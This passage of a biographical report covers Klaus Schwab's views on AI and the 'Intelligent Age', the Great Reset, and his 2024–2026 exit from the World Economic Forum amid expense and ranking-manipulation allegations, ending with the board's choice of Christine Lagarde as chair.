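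In these forecasts, AI takes over defined tasks inside existing companies. By late 2026 AI systems hold open-ended conversations with more than a billion people, carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Schwab was right that AI would reach white-collar work, which many people doubted in 2016, but he missed how general a single system would become. In the podcast interview he said that most of the technologies in the appendix had developed faster than he foresaw, and that AI was the one he had really underestimated.

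### The Great Reset

In June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Schwab and the then Prince of Wales launched a Forum initiative called the Great Reset. In July, Schwab and the economist Thierry Malleret published the book *COVID-19: The Great Reset*. Schwab proposed that governments, which were about to spend enormous sums on recovery anyway, use the money to change their economies. He suggested reforming taxes, ending fossil-fuel subsidies, investing in green infrastructure and directing new technologies to public needs such as health. Most of these ideas were already familiar from the stakeholder concept and the Forum's work on climate.

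The book itself is more a set of predictions than a plan. Schwab and Malleret discuss the pandemic's likely effects on the economy, politics, companies and private life. They expect governments to grow and supply chains to shorten, and they warn that tracking technology introduced to fight the virus could lead to permanent surveillance.

In most conspiracy theories about the Great Reset, a global elite planned the pandemic, or seized on it, to abolish private property and set up a world government. The book proposes neither, and Schwab wrote it after the pandemic had begun. The slogan "you'll own nothing and be happy", which people often attribute to him, comes from a 2016 Forum video based on an essay in which the Danish politician Ida Auken imagined a city in 2030.

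"Reset" was an odd name to choose for an organisation that critics already accused of unaccountable influence, because it suggests that somebody is in control. One can also reasonably object that a private foundation was using an emergency to promote its older programme. *The Great Narrative* (2022), also written with Malleret, draws on interviews with 50 thinkers to explore stories that might persuade people to cooperate.

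### The Intelligent Age

Schwab used the phrase "the intelligent age" at a summit in Dubai in February 2024, according to The Sociable's *WEF founder launches 'Schwab Academy' to guide humanity through the 'Intelligent Age'* (2025), and developed it in a Forum essay that September. He told the podcast that publishers had asked for a new edition of the 2016 book and that he had considered calling the new period the fifth industrial revolution. He decided that "industrial" was the wrong word because the period has more to do with thinking than with physical production. This brings him closer to Rifkin, since AI now supplies the new basic technology that his fourth revolution lacked.

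Since leaving the Forum, Schwab has published books through the Schwab Academy, a Geneva organisation he founded in 2025. The academy also plans courses and certificates based on the books.

| Book | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Thriving and Leading in the Intelligent Age* | October 2025 | Leadership |
| *Longevity and Retirement in the Intelligent Age* | 2025 | Longer lives |
| *Restoring Truth and Trust* | January 2026 | Shared facts and institutions |
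| *Universities, Professors, and Students in the Intelligent Age* | 2026 | Higher education |
| *The Competitive Enterprise in the Intelligent Age* | Probably 2026 | Companies |

Some listings date the universities book to 2025. In the January 2026 interview, however, Schwab still expected it that spring, and the University of Johannesburg's *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab to address AI* calls it his latest book when announcing the May lecture. Schwab still uses the older concept. TuneIn's audiobook listing, *Restoring Truth and Trust* (2026), shows a chapter on "Embracing Stakeholder Capitalism".

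Schwab's essays for *TIME* cover the same subjects as his books. In *The End of Business as Usual*, Schwab (2025) argues that a company's value now comes less from physical assets than from ideas, algorithms and the ability to learn. "If businesses pursue only efficiency, they will replace people," he writes, whereas businesses that pursue meaning and innovation will "elevate" them. He leaves the choice to business leaders and does not say what should happen when a competitor cuts staff and prices. The plant closure raised the same problem, with a foreign factory rather than software replacing the workers. TIME's author page summarises his essay of 2 July 2026, *Can Corporations Survive the Age of AI?*, with the stronger claim that AI is changing "what a company fundamentally is".

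Schwab expects machines to take over routine tasks at work and people to keep an advantage in judgement, ethics, creativity and wisdom. *Retirement Is a Strategic Mistake*, published on 1 March 2026, concludes that older workers will become more valuable and that companies should replace abrupt retirement with gradual transitions. The case for gradual retirement is good even without AI. His forecast that people will keep their advantage is shakier, because AI systems already do a good deal of non-routine work. Schwab seemed to concede this in Johannesburg, where he said that AI is replacing people's cognitive capabilities as machines once replaced their physical work. He has said that empathy, love and passion would then remain distinctively human, but he has not explained how many people could earn a living from them.

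His views on universities vary somewhat with his audience. Schwab (2026), in *Universities Must Reinvent Themselves for the Intelligent Age*, published on 14 April, calls them among the few institutions able to guide societies through the change. He proposes five reforms: teaching people throughout their lives, setting clear rules for using AI, breaking down the barriers between disciplines, changing courses faster, and stating what each university is for. He supports this with a projection that nearly 40 per cent of core job skills may need updating by 2030, close to the figure in the Forum's survey of employers. Six weeks later in Johannesburg he said, "You don't have to go to university anymore", on the grounds that Claude or ChatGPT can answer any question of knowledge. He said education should mainly teach capabilities. The two positions are compatible if universities stop being places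 to collect facts. But people need some knowledge to notice when a chatbot is wrong, and Schwab has an interest in the matter because his academy plans to offer lifelong learning. ETH Ambassadors' *Beyond the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2026) reports that he spoke that autumn about the future of universities and the "AI paradox" at ETH Zurich, his old university.

Schwab worries most about truth and trust. In *The Fragile Foundations of the Intelligent Age*, which *TIME* published on 5 January 2026, he argues that social media and AI-generated material have made it hard to tell what is authentic, so people no longer share the facts they need to disagree usefully. He adds that opaque algorithms in banks, hospitals and government offices widen the distance between citizens and decision-makers. He calls for more transparent institutions and credible sources of knowledge. In Johannesburg he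 was more optimistic, saying that anyone who makes "the necessary efforts" can find out the truth from an AI system. That may be true for a careful person with a factual question, but it does little for a society in which most people will not make the effort.

In a January 2025 essay for TIME, Schwab also warned that the benefits of AI could go to a few groups and regions, and that rivalry between the United States and China could crowd out cooperation. In February 2026 he said that intelligence was replacing energy as the main source of power, according to Republic World's *Has intelligence replaced energy as primary source of power* (2026). This somewhat overstates the shift, since AI runs on data centres that need a great deal of electricity.

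His most practical proposals are about law. Parliaments may take years to pass a rule, by which time the technology has changed, so he favours "adaptive legislation" that governments correct as they learn. He also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product on a small scale under supervision before general rules apply. Both approaches suit products whose faults show up early and do limited harm, but are less suited to a system whose first serious failure might be very large.

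Schwab hardly mentions loss of control in his recent writing. Many AI researchers worry that advanced AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop them, but none of the four *TIME* essays from October 2025 to April 2026 discusses this. In the podcast interview, Schwab mentions "gurus" who say that machines "will take over and will enslave humankind" and others who promise that AI will solve every problem. He calls for a "factual dialogue" without saying which fears he thinks are justified. When he said in Johannesburg that people may no longer be "completely in control", he was talking about the pace of change, and his advice was to adapt.

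Schwab had gone further in 2016, when *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", and mentioned the newly founded OpenAI as an interesting development. AI has since become far more capable and central to Schwab's work, but he now hardly discusses whether it can be controlled. One explanation is that he writes for executives and university heads, and prefers problems they can act on. It is still a large omission from a series meant to prepare people for the age of AI.

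## Leaving the Forum, 2024 to 2026

Schwab left the Forum in two stages, though news reports often treat them as one departure. In May 2024 the Forum announced that he would stop managing it, and he had done so by January 2025, in a handover that was orderly, at least on paper. On 21 April 2025 the Forum announced that he had also resigned as chair and trustee. His resignation came five days after an anonymous letter accused him of misusing the Forum's money.

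### From executive chairman to chair

The World Economic Forum announced the first step in a one-paragraph notice, *Institutional update* (2024). It called the change a "planned governance evolution" from an organisation run by its founder to one where the president and the managing board have full executive responsibility. Schwab stepped down as executive chairman but remained chair of the Board of Trustees. He kept a good deal of power because he still led the board that would choose his successor, and the president, Børge Brende, had long worked under him.

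In June 2024, a month after the notice, the *Wall Street Journal* reported allegations of harassment and discrimination at the Forum. The Forum replied that the article contained "significant inaccuracies and unsubstantiated speculation". The board still had outside lawyers investigate. Brussels Signal's *WEF drops founder Klaus Schwab amid allegations of wrongdoing*, which relays reporting by the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Zurich newspaper, identifies them as Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his firm. They had 70 allegations to examine.

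Accounts of what the lawyers found conflict. In March 2025 the Forum said they had found no legal violations by the organisation and had not substantiated the misconduct allegations against Schwab, according to Dugar of Reuters. According to the NZZ, the lawyers considered the allegations "substantial", and the Forum kept their report secret. The accounts cannot be checked without the report, but both could be true, because managers can treat staff badly without the Forum breaking the law or Schwab being personally at fault.

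The NZZ also reported that the allegations were one reason Schwab withdrew from daily management. The Forum announced the change before the article appeared and before Holder started work, which is evidence against this. But newspapers usually put such allegations to an organisation well before printing them, so the Forum may have known about the article in advance.

### The plan to leave by 2027

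At the start of April 2025, Schwab wrote to the trustees that he would "start the process" of stepping down as chair. He gave no date, but the Forum told the *Financial Times* that the process should be complete by January 2027. *Shepparton News* reported that he would stay until the board had appointed a successor.

Schwab reportedly wanted to be succeeded by Christine Lagarde, who was president of the European Central Bank (ECB) and a Forum trustee. Bilanz's *WEF* (2026), an excerpt from the journalist Dirk Schütz's book *Das WEF-Komplott* ("The WEF Plot"), calls her "the founder's favourite". Schütz writes that she and Schwab agreed on a timetable when they spoke on 14 April 2025. Schütz's coverage favours Schwab, but the NZZ, which has been much more critical of him, also reported that he wanted to stay until 2027 to install Lagarde.

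### The anonymous letter and the resignation

Two days after that conversation, at 5.05 a.m., the trustees received an anonymous email, nine pages long when printed, with the subject line "Governance failures and abuses of power at the WEF". The senders demanded that Schwab resign by 23 April and threatened to publish their documentation otherwise, according to a June 2025 article in Bilanz, a Swiss business magazine. The magazine understandably called this blackmail, but the senders' methods do not affect whether their accusations were true.

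The main accusation was that Schwab and his wife Hilde had mixed their private affairs with the Forum's resources. The letter alleged that he had asked junior employees to withdraw thousands of dollars from cash machines for him, paid for hotel massages with Forum money, charged private trips to the Forum and used its Geneva villa privately. On 23 April the *Financial Times* reported a further accusation that he had manipulated the Forum's research, including the *Global Competitiveness Report*.

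Schwab denied all the allegations. In a statement quoted in AFP's *WEF confirms investigation into claims against founder Schwab* (2025), he said there was "not a shadow of proof". Swissinfo's *Downfall in Davos* describes a written rebuttal in which he said he had reimbursed private costs. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025), a family spokesman said Schwab would sue whoever was behind the letter and "anybody who spreads these mistruths".

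Schwab told the newspaper *Blick* that he had begun defamation proceedings, while Le News, an English-language Swiss paper, reported a criminal complaint. Both probably refer to the same step, because defamation is a crime in Switzerland. The case is hard to pursue because he did not know the names of the people he was accusing, and press reports in July 2026 still mentioned the complaints but no ruling.

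Schwab had already left when the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the letter on 22 April. The board had held an extraordinary meeting on 20 April, Easter Sunday. The World Economic Forum said in a statement the next day that Schwab had told the trustees he was leaving the chair and the board with immediate effect "as I enter my 88th year", and that they "took note". It gave no other reason and did not mention the letter.

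The letter is a much more likely explanation for the timing than Schwab's age. He had turned 87 three weeks earlier, but at the beginning of the month the Forum still expected a process that could last until 2027.

The NZZ went further and reported that all 27 trustees had demanded Schwab's resignation after learning that he had threatened board members who recommended an investigation. Brussels Signal, which relays this report, does not describe the threats. They may have been legal threats, since his family was openly threatening legal action at the time. The family regretted that the board had not given Schwab a chance to speak to its members.

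### The leaked findings of July 2025

The board hired the Zurich law firm Homburger to conduct a second inquiry, this time into the letter's claims. On 20 July 2025, the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* reported that the firm's preliminary findings supported two of the accusations: that Schwab had manipulated economic reports and claimed unjustifiably high expenses. Schwab replied, "I am in a position to refute all the accusations," according to Bloomberg's *WEF Spat Heats Up as Schwab Denies Misconduct*.

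More details followed in the *Wall Street Journal*. Lazarus (2025), writing for *Fortune*, set out the reported findings about money together with Schwab's answers:

| Reported preliminary finding | Schwab's answer |
|---|---|
| More than $1.1 million in questionable travel expenses for the couple, many of them first-class tickets on Forum business | A long-standing "good-faith understanding" between the Forum and the Schwab Foundation, which his wife chairs, justified some of the spending |
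| About $63,000 for travel to places such as Venice, Miami and the Seychelles, with little or no evidence of a link to the Forum | He relied on assistants to separate private travel from work, and would repay anything the inquiry found to be personal |
| 14 hotel massages charged to the Forum, about half of which he later paid for | He always told assistants to bill him |
| A driver paid by the Forum on some holidays, and telephone costs at home | The driver also provided security, and he worked and hosted for the Forum at home |
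| Costly refurbishment of Villa Mundi, a Forum property on Lake Geneva, which Hilde Schwab then used largely for private purposes | The couple denied directing the interior design or holding private events there |
| Gifts that broke the Forum's rules, including fur coats, Tiffany cufflinks and Russian tea sets | He gave most gifts to charity and displayed others, such as the tea sets, at headquarters. He did not specifically recall the rest |

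Many of the tickets behind the headline figure of over $1 million were for genuine Forum trips. The investigators apparently objected to these because Hilde Schwab had no formal role at the Forum and was only accompanying her husband. It is fair to ask whether an organisation should pay for its founder's wife to fly first class, but that is a separate question from whether he charged it for holidays. The trips with no clear link to the Forum came to $63,000, equal to about 6 per cent of the larger sum.

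The claim about rankings is more serious for the Forum itself, because governments quote competitiveness rankings to voters and investors, and the rankings are worth little if the publisher adjusts them for political reasons. The fullest version of the claim appeared a year later, in July 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents from the inquiry. Statement's *Klaus Schwab Wants to Force His Way Back* summarises the article. In 2017 and 2018, Schwab allegedly held back an improvement in Britain's ranking because he did not want Brexit supporters to use it. In 2022, after a Southeast Asian country had slipped in the rankings, he allegedly passed an unpublished draft of the report to one of its senior officials and then ordered a delay, and the report never came out.

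The head of an institute may have good reason to question a surprising result before publication, such as a suspected error in the data. Wanting to keep an argument from one side of a referendum debate would not be a good reason. Schwab has denied the allegations throughout.

He was also angry about the leaks and accused the board of breaking an agreement to keep the process confidential. He said that he felt "deceived" and would not be available for further questions, but that he had cooperated fully until then. The trustees also condemned the leaks, and said they would judge the results by the facts that emerged from the investigation.

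### What the board concluded

The board announced its judgement on 15 August 2025, about two weeks before the law firm's expected deadline. In its statement, the World Economic Forum said the board had commissioned a "reputable and independent law firm" but did not name it. The conclusions are the board's own. It found "no evidence of material wrongdoing by Klaus Schwab" and no evidence of "any misconduct" by Hilde Schwab. It did find "minor irregularities", which it attributed to "blurred lines between personal contributions and Forum operations" and deep commitment rather than any intention to do wrong.

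The board wrote that some employees had "expressed the views of not having been treated to their satisfaction". It said it deeply regretted these situations and had taken measures in response. It also regretted the publicity and the "undue pressure" on the couple.

Many reports presented this as a full acquittal. AFP reported in *Davos founder Schwab cleared of misconduct by WEF probe* that the inquiry "found nothing improper in his conduct", and Reuters wrote in July 2026 that it had cleared him of "any wrongdoing". The board's finding was more limited. It qualified its conclusion about Schwab with the word "material", did not do so for his wife, and listed irregularities in the next sentence.

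"Material" is also a vague word. In accounting, a sum is material if it is large enough to affect someone's decisions. The Forum has a turnover of almost €500 million a year, so $1.1 million spread over several years is tiny by that standard, though it is a lot of money for two people's travel. The statement gives no threshold. The trustees may have accepted every expense figure in the press and still found nothing material, or they may have decided that the figures were wrong.

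The statement is good evidence of what the board decided, and it matters that people with access to the findings closed the case in Schwab's favour. But it does not show whether Homburger's lawyers agreed with the board, or which allegations they thought they had proved. Their report would show this, but the Forum did not release it with the statement, and nearly a year later the press was still relying on leaked documents for its contents. The trustees also had a stake in the outcome. Many had sat on the board while the spending took place, Schwab was threatening to go to court, and they had an annual meeting to promote.

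The documents reported in July 2026 are the main reason to doubt the summary. According to Statement, the lawyers told the board between June and August 2025 of systematic bullying, psychological pressure and discrimination over pregnancy and age. They also described a pattern of using the Forum to pay for a lavish private life. If that is right, the phrase "not having been treated to their satisfaction" greatly understated the allegations. The public statement did not mention the rankings.

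But whoever leaks documents chooses which pages to pass on, and findings from June may have changed by August, after Schwab gave his answers. No court has ruled on any of this, and the board's decision, which Schwab treats as having cleared him, remains the only formal result.

### Schwab's attempt to return

The same *Wall Street Journal* report gave terms for his departure. Schwab received a pension payment of about $7 million, then about $200,000 for the couple to vacate their offices and pay for a private assistant. In return, he agreed to take no further active role in the Forum. A large pension is not surprising after more than fifty years and is not evidence for or against the allegations.

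Although he had his Schwab Academy, by mid-2026 he wanted to return to the Forum, according to letters to trustees that the newspaper had seen. He asked for an advisory role with a say in the Forum's future leadership, access to its offices, security, and payment of at least half his legal costs. He also threatened to sue board members, whom he accused of spending money on advisers to damage his life's work.

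On 6 July, the day this report appeared, Schwab made news with another complaint, saying that a routine security check had found a listening device in his home office in Geneva (Stan, *Klaus Schwab says he found a bug in his home office*, 2026). He filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown, and prosecutors took up the case (Bilanz, *Abhörwanze bei Klaus Schwab entdeckt*, 2026). Nobody has publicly established who planted the device or when, so there is no basis for connecting it with the Forum.

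### From Brabeck-Letmathe to Lagarde

Stan's article also wrongly names Brende as the Forum's day-to-day head and Peter Brabeck-Letmathe as interim chair. Both had left by then. Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé and a trustee for 30 years, took over from Schwab on 20 April 2025. His resignation took effect on 12 August, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025*, three days before the board announced the result of the inquiry. Allen writes that Brabeck-Letmathe had fallen out with Schwab.

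On 15 August the trustees replaced him with two interim co-chairs, Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug maker Roche. Brende resigned in February 2026 over a matter unrelated to Schwab, and Alois Zwinggi succeeded him, at first on an interim basis. According to Schütz, Fink and Hoffmann dropped "interim" from their titles at the end of that month. The World Economic Forum's statement on Brende's departure already calls them simply co-chairs, though news agencies were still using the old title in December.

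The change of title raised the question of how long they meant to stay. In late June they proposed a smaller board that would concentrate power among fewer people, which the 28 trustees rejected, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026). By late August a majority backed Lagarde, in what Bilanz called a revolt against the leadership. Lagarde seemed willing but wanted to be sure that the Forum had fully resolved its tensions with Schwab, according to one source in Bloomberg's *Lagarde Is Still Being Pursued by the WEF for Its Top Job*.

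On 4 December 2026 the board voted unanimously to offer Lagarde the chair. If she takes it up, Schwab will have the successor he reportedly wanted, about two months later than the Forum planned in April 2025. He had no vote, and she would have been an obvious candidate without his support because she had led the International Monetary Fund before the ECB and had been a trustee for years.

Lagarde will leave the ECB on 7 February 2027, nearly nine months before her term ends, and is due to start at the Forum in the second half of March, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). Her appointment is not yet final, because she has said only that she plans to accept once the ECB's Ethics Committee has assessed the move, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026). Fink and Hoffmann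 will remain co-chairs until she starts.
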